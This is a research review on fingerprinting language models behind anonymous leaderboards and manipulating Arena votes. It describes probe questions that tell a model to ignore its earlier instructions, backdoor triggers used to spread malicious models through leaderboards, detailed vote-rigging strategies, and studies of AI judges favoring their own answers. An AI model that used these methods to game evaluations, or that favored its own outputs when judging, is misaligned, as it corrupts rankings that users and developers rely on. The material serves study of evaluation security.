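Refusals change as developers revise their training, so a detector needs recent examples. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Most of the recent models in the study also gave mainly ethical reasons for refusing. If developers keep moving toward the same style, refusals will become less useful for identifying models.

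*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies a model by how its internal activations change when it refuses a request. The method relies on earlier evidence that refusing shifts these activations in a consistent direction. This direction stays similar when someone modifies the model, but differs between model families. The method can therefore help a developer show that another company's model derives from its own. A voter can't use it, because extracting the fingerprint requires the model's parameters.

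### Dating what a model knows

A model's training data ends at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. If a model knows about an event in March but not about several major events in June, its cutoff probably lies between those dates. If the answers were perfectly reliable, an attacker could halve the range of possible dates with each question and narrow a two-year range to the right month in five questions.

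Real answers are much less reliable. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used 1,713 questions about unpredictable events in the news since 2021, or about seven a week. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and looked for dates at which a model's average score suddenly fell. Their algorithm divides the timeline into stretches and minimizes

total cost = variation of scores within the stretches + penalty × number of breaks

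The algorithm could always improve the fit by adding another break, so the penalty limits breaks to places where the scores change substantially. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward.

The table compares these measured breaks with the cutoffs that developers published and the ones that the models themselves gave.

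| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | October 2023 | July 2024 |
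| Mistral Medium 3.1 | None | November 2024 | February 2023, July 2024 |

A stated cutoff may be the date of the newest document in the training data, even if the model saw little text from the preceding months. *Dated Data* (2024) gives two more reasons why a model's knowledge may be older than its stated cutoff. Large collections of web pages contain much text older than the collection itself, and developers' attempts to remove duplicates can leave several old versions of the same page. The model may then learn older facts better than newer ones. Developers also train models to decline questions about events after a certain date, which can hide what a model knows.

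Knowledge cutoffs do not separate models well. Three models from DeepSeek and two from Mistral all had their last break in July 2024. Thirteen of the 35 models in the study, from nine companies, had a break in February 2023. The companies may have used the same web data, or the questions may have become harder at that point. Either way, the date is weak evidence of who made a model.

A voter also can't ask 1,713 questions in each battle, and a few may not be enough. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.72 out of 2 on events before its measured cutoff, so a wrong answer from that model is weak evidence that the event came later. A right answer means little if the model can search the web. Dated questions are more useful for ruling out candidates. If a model without search can describe several unpredictable events of 2025, its training data didn't end in 2023.

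### Eight questions for 42 models

Pasquini and colleagues combined several of these signals in LLMmap, a tool for finding out which model an application uses. They looked for questions with two properties. Different models should give different answers, and one model should keep giving similar answers when its system prompt or randomness settings change. For a question q and a measure d of the distance between two answers, they defined these as

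difference between models = average of d(answer from model v, answer from model v′)

variation within a model = average of d(answer under settings s, answer under settings s′)

A good question makes the first number large and the second small. They wrote or generated about 50 candidates, then chose questions one at a time, always adding the one that most improved the accuracy of the set so far. A question that reveals little alone could still earn a place by separating models that the others confused. The final eight were:

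- two questions about who made the model and which model it is
- two about its training, on the size of the data and the cutoff date
- one harmful request
- two on subjects where training strongly shapes the answer, climate change and the September 11 attacks
- one greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish

Three of the eight also told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. For one question about the model's maker, this raised accuracy by 4%.

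LLMmap identifies a model by asking it eight questions. It converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines the eight lists to pick the most likely model. It picked correctly among 42 models 95.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random guessing. Three questions were enough for 90% accuracy, well above what Min and colleagues' classifier achieved with one ordinary answer.

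Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether system prompts could hide a model. They collected 60 prompts, for roles such as a bank's financial adviser and a library assistant, and used half for training and half for testing. They also varied the randomness settings, and in about a fifth of the setups they added retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. The 95.3% figure comes entirely from system prompts and settings that the classifier had not seen in training, so it is good evidence that ordinary customization doesn't disguise a model.

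Changing the model itself disguises it better. LLMmap identified Llama 3 70B correctly only about 85% of the time, mainly because it confused the model with a version that another company had trained further. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a harder test, in which LLMmap had to match 22 modified models to their originals. Its first choice was right for five, and the right model was among its top three for 11. A fingerprint of a public model might therefore fail to match a version customized for Arena, like the one Meta entered in 2025.

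New models are also harder to identify. A second version of LLMmap stores a fingerprint for each known model, so users can add models without retraining the network. It was about 81% accurate on models that it had not trained on but whose fingerprints were in its database. For a model missing from the database, as most codenamed models would be, the best possible result is to label it unknown. An additional classifier correctly distinguished known from unknown models 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

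The method works with different sets of questions. Pasquini and colleagues also tried sets of 30 ordinary requests, such as recommending a movie or describing a painting, and reached about 90% accuracy with enough of them. In another test, they replaced any answer that contained a name or a refusal, which cut the accuracy of the original eight questions by more than half. Accuracy recovered when they switched to other kinds of questions.

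On Arena, the main obstacle is the number of questions. A target model appears in only about 1.6% of battles, so an attacker who asked all eight questions every time would need about 500 questions for each useful vote. The attacker could reduce this number by leaving most battles after the first answer or two. Repeating the same odd questions would still be conspicuous, though, and the two about the model's identity could trigger the filter.

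### Tokenizers and signals that a voting page hides

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. One tokenizer might keep "fingerprint" as a single token, while another splits it into "finger" and "print". Developers often use one tokenizer for a family of models, so evidence about the tokenizer can suggest which family a model belongs to.

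The simplest such evidence is a token count. Companies that sell access to models through an API, a connection for other software, usually charge by the token and report how many each request used. Someone can send the same text to an unknown model and to known tokenizers and compare the counts. A hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens each time, so the difference between the counts for two texts can still be compared. However, models from different companies can share a tokenizer, and an intermediary that resells access may count tokens in its own way. A voting page normally shows only the answer, but token counts can help trace a codenamed model if its developer also offers it through an API.

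Glitch tokens might help identify the model behind an answer. These are strings in a model's vocabulary that hardly ever appeared in its training text, and the model may respond strangely when asked to repeat one. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which confused older ChatGPT models. Both *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* and Pasquini and colleagues' paper suggest using glitch tokens to identify models, but neither tested the method, and Pasquini and colleagues were unsure how reliable it would be. A developer can also remove a known glitch token by changing the vocabulary.

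Some APIs also reveal the probabilities a model assigned to possible next tokens. These contain much more information than the finished text, and *Beyond QA Matching* uses them in its identification method.

| Signal | Where an outsider can observe it |
|---|---|
| Stated name, refusals, answers to dated questions | Voting page |
| Reaction to rare tokens | Voting page |
| Token counts | API |
| Probabilities of possible next tokens | API, if the developer reveals them |
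| Internal direction of refusal | Only with the model's parameters |

### What only the developer can see

A developer can recognize its own model more easily. If Arena gets the model's answers through the developer's API, the developer can log them and check whether an answer shown in a battle is in the log. Long answers almost never match word for word by chance, so this method avoids the false alarms that are a problem for classifiers when the target model is rare. It also leaves no mark in the text for Arena or other voters to find. It doesn't work if another company hosts the model, as often happens with open models.

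Watermarks work without a log. In one common kind, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the system slightly favors tokens from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favored tokens. An unmarked answer of 200 tokens would have about 100 from the favored half, with a standard deviation of about seven. An answer with 130 would be more than four standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked answers.

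This kind of watermark is present whatever the prompt, so its owner can check for it with a new question every time. Companies have legitimate reasons to watermark text, such as helping people recognize AI output, so a watermark is not evidence of cheating. Outsiders can rarely use one to identify a model, since many models have none and developers normally keep the details secret.

A developer can also train a model to respond in a recognizable way to a particular input, known as a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, studied this as part of a larger threat in which an attacker uses a high rank to spread a model with hidden harmful behavior. They train the model for several goals at once, including being recognizable to its owner and remaining useful in general, because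 a model that behaved oddly all the time would lose honest votes. They applied this method to models that produce text, images and speech. For sites where users can't write their own prompts, they suggest a watermark or a distinctive style instead of a trigger.

A trained response, unlike a log, stays in the model when another company hosts it. But it is riskier for the developer, because anyone who discovers the trigger can test the public model for the response. A developer can avoid this risk by leaving the model unchanged and finding passages it learned unusually well in training to use as prompts. None of these methods helps a developer recognize a competitor's model.

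## Experiments on judges who recognise or favour a model

Recognizing a model can bias even a voter who isn't trying to rig the results. In a label experiment, researchers show the same answers under different names, so any change in the ratings comes from the names. Other experiments hide the names and check whether judges that recognize a model also prefer it. A correlation between the two is harder to interpret, because a judge may prefer an answer for its quality or familiar style without identifying who wrote it.

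### How names change people's ratings

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page gave the model's name, release year and capability scores. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a stronger model from the same company for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Before using the model, people who read the inflated description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the deflated one. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use differed less, at 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5.

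The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close, even though people shown inflated descriptions were using weaker models on average. The description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's real ability. This is good evidence that reputation affects ratings even after people have used a model. But participants didn't compare two answers side by side, as Arena voters do, and the page told them much more than the model's name.

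In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 US adults debated a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o. People who expected a Chinese model began with less trust in its good intentions, but they trusted its competence just as much and changed their opinions by about as much. Because both brands were invented, the experiment can't show the effect of loyalty to a real one.

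The experiment closest to a vote is in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which collected 2,780 human responses on how well passages matched a literary style. People chose the AI-written passages 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct, and 61.5% when the labels attributed them to a human. On Arena, that shift of 13.7 percentage points would equal nearly 100 rating points. But labels naming two AI brands would probably shift people's choices less than the labels "human" and "AI" did.

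If brand names sway voters, well-known companies may gain the most. In a survey reported in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 54% of people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, and the figure for Gemini was 60%.

### Whether people can tell models apart

There is very little direct evidence on how well people can identify models whose names are hidden. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that Sun and the other researchers behind the five-chatbot classifier tried the task themselves. They chose correctly between two models only 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They knew these models' habits unusually well, so most voters would probably do worse, although someone who uses one model every day might recognize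 it more easily.

A voter loyal to one brand who guessed with 65% accuracy would help the favored model in 65% of its battles and hurt it in 35%, so the net effect would be 30% of what a visible name would cause. The effect should be even smaller on Arena, which has more than a hundred models.

In most experiments on recognition, people judge only whether a human or an AI wrote something. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. Users and therapists in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) distinguished AI answers from therapists' answers better than chance. This ability did not predict their ratings, so people can apparently recognize a source and still judge its answers on other grounds.

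Judges can also prefer a familiar style without recognizing it. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that hid the two models' names. Among users who posted their results, a slight majority preferred GPT-5, but many chose GPT-4o. These users selected themselves, so the split is weak evidence about the public, but it suggests that people can remain attached to a model even when its name is hidden.

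### Self-recognition in AI judges

Many evaluations use AI models as judges, which are easier to experiment on because researchers can question them thousands of times and retrain them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) began much of this research with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They showed each model two summaries of a news article, one of its own and one by another model or a person, and asked which was better and, separately, which the model had written. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because the models often chose based on position rather than text. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the order changed, and GPT-4 reversed 25%.

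GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. All three models tested preferred their own summaries to the alternatives more often than seemed justified.

To test whether recognition causes this preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using 500 articles. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference.

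The researchers acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove causation. Training a model to choose its own summary when asked about authorship might also teach it to choose that summary when asked about quality. They also swapped the labels on the summaries. On one of the two article collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one.

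### Favoritism, quality and plain bad judgment

A strong model that usually picks its own answer may simply be right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge with a panel of three other AI models:

self-preference = how often the judge picks its own answer − how often the panel picks that answer

In one test, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. The panel picked Qwen's answers slightly more often, 54.5% of the time, so by this measure Qwen showed no bias towards its own answers. Bias was greater in smaller models, at 2.1 points for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 41.7 points for one with half a billion. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

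A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can also get a high self-preference score. Suppose the panel picks a small model's answer 8% of the time. If the small model judges at random, it picks its own answer 50% of the time, so its self-preference score is 42 points even though it doesn't favor its own answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse:

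excess self-preference = how often the judge picks its own worse answer − how often it picks another model's worse answer

The half-billion-parameter Qwen model picked its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, so its choices were close to random. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured exceeded the control.

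The original GPT-4 result did not hold up in this test. On one of the article collections, GPT-4 picked its own worse summaries 49% of the time and other models' worse summaries 67% of the time. That comparison covers only 59 cases, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. Some favoritism remained elsewhere. On the MMLU exam, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers 43% of the time.

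The control assumes that the two worse answers are about equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues repeated it for a subset of comparisons using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent. However, most of the judges they tested were small or old by 2026 standards.

### Eight recent models rank one another

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight newer models answer 620 medical questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unnamed answers, with instructions not to guess who wrote them. The main measure holds the answer fixed and changes the judge:

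rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places.

| Judge | Share of competitors ranked below its own answer | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 1.24 |
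| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges also ranked it highly, so its high ranking of itself was mostly deserved. The GPT models had the largest bias.

Random mistakes can't explain all of this. They pull answers toward the middle of a ranking, which could explain why the Qwen models placed their own weak answers a little higher. But random mistakes would have moved Opus 5's answers down, and Opus 5 placed its own answers even higher than the other judges did.

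The bias was large enough to change the order of the models. With all eight judges counted, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Leaving out each model's vote for itself would give 4.67 for Sol and 4.47 for Sonnet, putting Sonnet ahead.

This design can't show whether a model favours its own work or has different standards. If training rewarded careful hedging, for example, a model would write hedged answers and also rank them highly. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so there was no outside check on which model's standards were better.

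### Names, familiar style and related models

Hiding the names made almost no difference to how biased these AI judges were. On 200 of the questions, their average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

False names can have a much larger effect. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), preference for Claude's texts fell from 60% under its own name to 18% when they were labeled "Gemini". The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that AI judges changed their verdicts on identical texts once they were told the source, and showed a strong bias against Chinese authors. This is compatible with the findings of Ansari and colleagues, who used only true names. If a judge already favors its own style, the correct name gives it little new information, whereas a false name conflicts with the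 style.

Changing the style also reduces the bias. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same livelier style, the self-preference score of an untuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting makes an answer less familiar and harder to recognize, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Recent models can often tell which company's model wrote a text, but naming the exact model is much harder. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models and asked other models to name the source, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2, the best at naming exact models, did so correctly for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A judge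 that used this ability to favor its own texts would therefore tend to favor its whole family of models.

The medical rankings fit this pattern. Each company had two models in the test, and together they ranked their company's answers 1.27 places higher than other companies' models did. Combined with the 1.22 average, this implies that a model ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher than other companies' models did, and that the company's other model ranked them about 1.2 places higher. The other model's preference could come from either recognition or shared standards.

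A judge may also favor other companies' models that were trained on its outputs. The three best identifiers in Desai and colleagues' experiment attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. The researchers consider this consistent with reports that both companies trained models on Claude's answers. A Claude judge might therefore favor these competitors, but the experiment measured only recognition. Chen and colleagues found some indirect support for this possibility when they trained two different models on the same data. Both models' self-preference fell, as one would expect if each now found the other's answers more familiar.

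### AI participants facing unnamed models

Some evaluations have AI models talk to one another or vote on one another's work under neutral labels. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), a model discusses an emotional problem with another model, identified only as "Partner", and then rates that model. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has models rank one another's answers and also removes distinctive formatting and style where possible. This addresses the problem in the medical rankings, where models favored their own answers without seeing any names, but distinctive wording is hard to remove without changing the answer.

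*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) tested whether models can identify the model they are interacting with. The models were reasonably good at naming the other model's family, and DeepSeek's were especially good at identifying other companies' models. Exact versions were again much harder to name. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got them right between 0% and 26% of the time, depending on which model it was identifying.

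When a model recognizes its opponent's family, the negotiation or game would change only if the model then treated that family differently. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* gives some reason to expect this. Models in the study rated security technology and medical chatbots built on themselves or on a competitor, and some of the models were told that they were the competitor. The ratings shifted with the identity each model was given. However, these models were given the names, while a participant in a blind contest would have to infer its opponent's identity from the messages.

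## Simulations of vote manipulation

An attacker who can recognize a model still needs enough battles to change its rank. To estimate how many, researchers add a simulated attacker's votes to past Arena votes and recalculate the ratings. In the largest such simulation, raising a leading model by one place took 300 to 1,300 adversarial votes, but usually tens of thousands of interactions, because the attacker had to wait for the right model to appear. Attackers who also vote in battles between other models can get the same result with far fewer interactions, though they often have to cast more votes.

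### Replaying 1.7 million votes

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* started from 1,670,250 real votes by 477,322 users on 129 models. The simulation then repeated four steps:

1. The attacker starts a battle between two randomly drawn models.
2. A detector, which the researchers assumed to be 95% accurate, checks both answers for the target model.
3. If the detector finds the target, the attacker votes for it, or against it when the aim is to lower its rank. Otherwise the attacker leaves without voting.
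4. After every 1,000 interactions, the program recalculates all the ratings and checks the target's rank.

| Target model | Change in rank | Real votes it already had | Adversarial votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
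| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needed about 65 interactions for each vote, because any one of the 129 models appears in only about 1.6% of battles. Nearly all the work therefore goes into starting battles that turn out to be useless. At 30 seconds per battle, 206,000 interactions would take one person about 72 days without a break. (Two of the interaction counts for GPT-4o mini are much too low for this ratio and may be misprints.)

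Voting in battles that don't help the attack, instead of leaving them, does not greatly reduce the number of interactions needed. When the simulated attacker voted at random or chose a tie in these battles, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first still took 192,000 to 196,000 interactions.

The number of votes needed also doesn't rise evenly with each place, because it depends on the gaps between ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 322 votes to reach fourth place but 2,367 to reach third.

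### Why models with few votes move more easily

A Bradley–Terry rating summarizes all of a model's battles, so each new vote counts for less as the record grows. If all of a model's opponents have the same rating, and that rating stays fixed, then

rating gain = 400 × log10((old wins + new wins) / old wins)

Suppose a model has won half of its battles and an attacker adds 100 wins. With 2,443 battles on record, as Llama 13B had, the model gains about 14 points. With GPT-4o's 77,509 battles, it gains less than half a point.

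The formula also shows why weak models are easier to promote. They tend to have few old wins because they have received fewer votes and won a smaller share of their battles. Low-ranked models needed, on average, only 30% as many votes as high-ranked ones to move up a few places. Llama 13B climbed 50 places with 1,304 votes, less than half the number Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed to climb four.

Raising GPT-4o from third to first took almost as many votes as the 1,880 needed to raise GPT-4o mini from fourth to first, because GPT-4o had four times as many votes on record. Lowering GPT-4o by one place took 3,125 votes, compared with 557 for the top-ranked model.

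The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many interactions manipulation would take on a more recent leaderboard. In November 2026, seven points separated first and second place. A model with 20,000 battles, half of them wins, would need about 410 extra wins to gain seven points. If the model appeared in one battle in fifty, collecting those wins would take about 20,500 interactions.

### How a vote between two other models can move a third

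An attacker can also influence the target's rank by voting in battles that don't include the target. Bradley–Terry compares models through their shared opponents, so a change in one model's rating affects the ratings of models it has been compared with.

In a hypothetical example, a leaderboard has three models, A, B and the target T. A and B have met 100 times and won 50 battles each. T has won 48 of its 100 battles against A and has never met B. A and B therefore have equal ratings, and T is 14 points behind both.

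The attacker now casts ten votes for A over B. A has then won 60 of its 110 battles against B, which puts it 32 points ahead. T's record against A hasn't changed, so T must still be 14 points behind A, which puts it 18 points ahead of B. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so B stays at 1,000 in the table.

| Model | Rating before | Rating after ten votes for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,032 |
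| B | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| T | 986 | 1,018 |

T has moved from third place to second without taking part in any of the ten battles.

The effect is weaker when the target has met many opponents, as most models on Arena have. If T had also won 48 of 100 battles against B, the same ten votes would have reduced its deficit to B from 14 points to 3, and T would have stayed in third place. The attacker can also use a simpler method when T is just behind A, which is to vote for B over A. Each such vote lowers A's rating and helps T pass it.

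### Voting in every battle

Min and colleagues used this property to design attacks in which the attacker can vote in any battle. They tried two versions that differ in what the attacker knows.

The first version needs the full record of past votes. For each battle, the attacker's program has four choices: the first model wins, the second wins, a tie, or no vote. It recalculates all the ratings under each choice and picks the choice that most improves the target's rating relative to the model one place above it.

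The second version needs only the public ratings. It estimates the effect of each choice with the Elo formula from chess:

new rating = old rating + step size × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The program then picks the option that gives the target the best predicted win rates against the two models in the battle.

Min and colleagues tested both versions on six models whose average starting rank was 92nd out of 129. In the simplest test, the attacker knew all the models' names. After 20,000 new battles, voting only when the target appeared raised it by about 4 places, averaged across four variants that differ in what the attacker does when the target is absent. The best variant raised it by 5 places. Voting in every battle raised the target by 5 places after only 5,000 battles and by about 10 after 20,000.

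The two papers count votes differently, which makes this comparison easy to misread. Min and colleagues count every new battle as a "vote", even if the attacker abstains, while *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* would call each of these an "interaction". A given target appears about 310 times in 20,000 battles, so an attacker who otherwise abstains casts about 310 votes. An attacker who votes in every battle may cast nearly 20,000. The second attacker gains about twice as many places per battle but casts up to 65 times as many votes, which is a disadvantage if the site limits or inspects votes.

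Min and colleagues then made the attack harder by changing one condition at a time. The table shows the average number of places gained in 20,000 battles.

| Condition | Best target-only attack | Every battle, full vote records | Every battle, public ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names known | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Names missing in 30% of battles | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Names missing in 50% of battles | 3 | 4 | 6 |
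| Target appears half as often | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Other users add 100,000 votes | 4 | 10 | 8 |

Even when the target never appeared, the attacker could raise it by 5 or 6 places. Hiding the target's identity therefore wouldn't be enough to stop manipulation if attackers could still recognize its rivals. Missing names weakened the version with full vote records more. Min and colleagues think this is because that version uses its own earlier votes in the calculation, including those based on wrong identifications.

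The gains were much smaller near the top. In a test on 22 other models, many of them highly ranked, voting in every battle raised the target model about 2 places on average, compared with 1 place for voting only in battles that included it. GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place under every strategy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from fifth to fourth.

Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 25 models and their own classifier, which named the right model for 79% of answers. The attacker raised four target models by an average of about 5 places with full vote records and about 3 with only public ratings. A target-only attacker gained just under 2 places, even though the researchers assumed this attacker always recognized the target. The attack still worked with prompts outside the classifier's training data, and after the researchers added five models the classifier had never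 seen.

The test's identification step is realistic, but its leaderboard is less so. It used only about 23,000 past votes, or about 1,840 battles per model on average, and ratings based on so few battles are easy to change. The 3-place figure is more relevant to outsiders than the 5-place figure, because they can see Arena's current ratings but don't have every vote behind them.

### Voting against the leaders

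Cho and Kim tested a strategy between these two extremes. Their attacker votes for the target when it appears, votes against any of the three models ranked highest when the attack began, and otherwise abstains. The attacker needs only four detectors, one for the target and one for each rival.

InterPol's developers ran their simulation on about 140,000 battles that Arena released in July 2025, recalculating the ratings after every 100 new votes. The table shows what it took to raise OpenAI's o3 from fifth place using their detector.

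| Goal | Voting only for o3 | Also voting against the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 45,800 interactions, 1,618 votes | 22,200 interactions, 3,066 votes |
| 2nd place | 16,800 interactions, 564 votes | 2,000 interactions, 243 votes |
| 3rd place | 13,000 interactions, 442 votes | 1,300 interactions, 158 votes |
| 4th place | 1,000 interactions, 37 votes | 500 interactions, 53 votes |

Reaching first place took half as many interactions but nearly twice as many votes. For second and third place, the attacker needed fewer of both. o3 could reach these positions partly because the models above it fell, and a vote against a close rival can narrow the gap as much as a vote for o3.

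Voting against the leaders reduced the number of interactions needed by about 70% on average across the four goals. Improving the detector had a much smaller effect. With the same voting strategy, attackers using InterPol needed an average of 19% fewer interactions than those using earlier identification methods. The reduction was larger for models that started lower in the ranking. Raising Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 45th to first took 64,700 interactions with InterPol, 70,600 with an ordinary neural classifier and 109,100 with a detector that only counted characters. Moving o3 to first took 22,200 interactions with either InterPol or a detector that only counted words.

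That last result seems unlikely to hold in a real attack. In Cho and Kim's identification tests on Arena prompts, a detector based on word count picked the target's answer out of two only 56% to 79% of the time, depending on the target. It should raise false alarms in a large share of battles, yet the simulated attacker using it voted in fewer than 10% of interactions. Like the simulation with 1.7 million votes, this one seems to count only correct alarms. If Cho and Kim had counted mistaken votes, the weakest detectors would probably have done much worse, and better detection would look more valuable.

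The comparison with the ordinary neural classifier is less vulnerable to this problem, because that classifier was right about 90% of the time. InterPol needed 4% fewer interactions than the classifier to move DeepSeek-V3 from 15th to first, and 8% fewer for Llama 4 Scout's move. An attacker who already has a good detector would therefore gain more from choosing better votes than from improving the detector further.

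### Careless voters

Inattentive voters can also shift a ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated people voting without reading by randomizing some of the outcomes in a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models. Of the three models they examined, Llama 2 13B rose five places, Mistral 7B fell five and Llama 2 7B stayed where it was when 10% of the votes were random. With 1% random, only Mistral 7B moved, by two places.

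Adversarial votes had a larger effect than random votes because they all push a model in the same direction, while random votes can move it either way. When an attacker promoting the target cast 10% of the votes, all three models rose, by between 4 and about 10 places.

Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many real voters are careless. Individual careless votes are hard to identify because honest people also disagree about open-ended questions. In a small experiment, four computer science students rated answers on features such as organization and reasoning, with clear instructions and no time limit. They agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. A surprising vote is therefore weak evidence that the voter was careless or dishonest.

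### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) investigated how many real votes they would have to remove to change the leader. Testing every combination of votes would take far too long, so they used a program to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. Surprising results, such as a top model's loss to a weak one, have the most influence. The program removes the votes that most help the leading model stay ahead, then recalculates the ratings to confirm that the order has changed. Every reported change is therefore real, but the program may miss a smaller set of votes that would also work.

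Researchers found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. Two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied for the top spot, and the removed votes were the second-place version's losses to two much weaker models, Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena 7B. One battle was about making a Python package and the other about programming projects for a student's CV. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's in both cases.

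Other rankings were also sensitive:

| Votes or results | Number removed to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

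MT-Bench was the most robust of the AI rankings. It uses expert judges and 80 carefully chosen questions, which may make the differences between models clearer.

Most of the fragility comes from small gaps between the top models. Huang and colleagues had to remove 38 votes to change the leader after excluding every battle involving the second-place model, and 63 after excluding the models in second to fifth place. Arena's margins of error help somewhat. When the researchers ranked models with overlapping margins as tied, they had to remove 29 votes to change which models shared first place.

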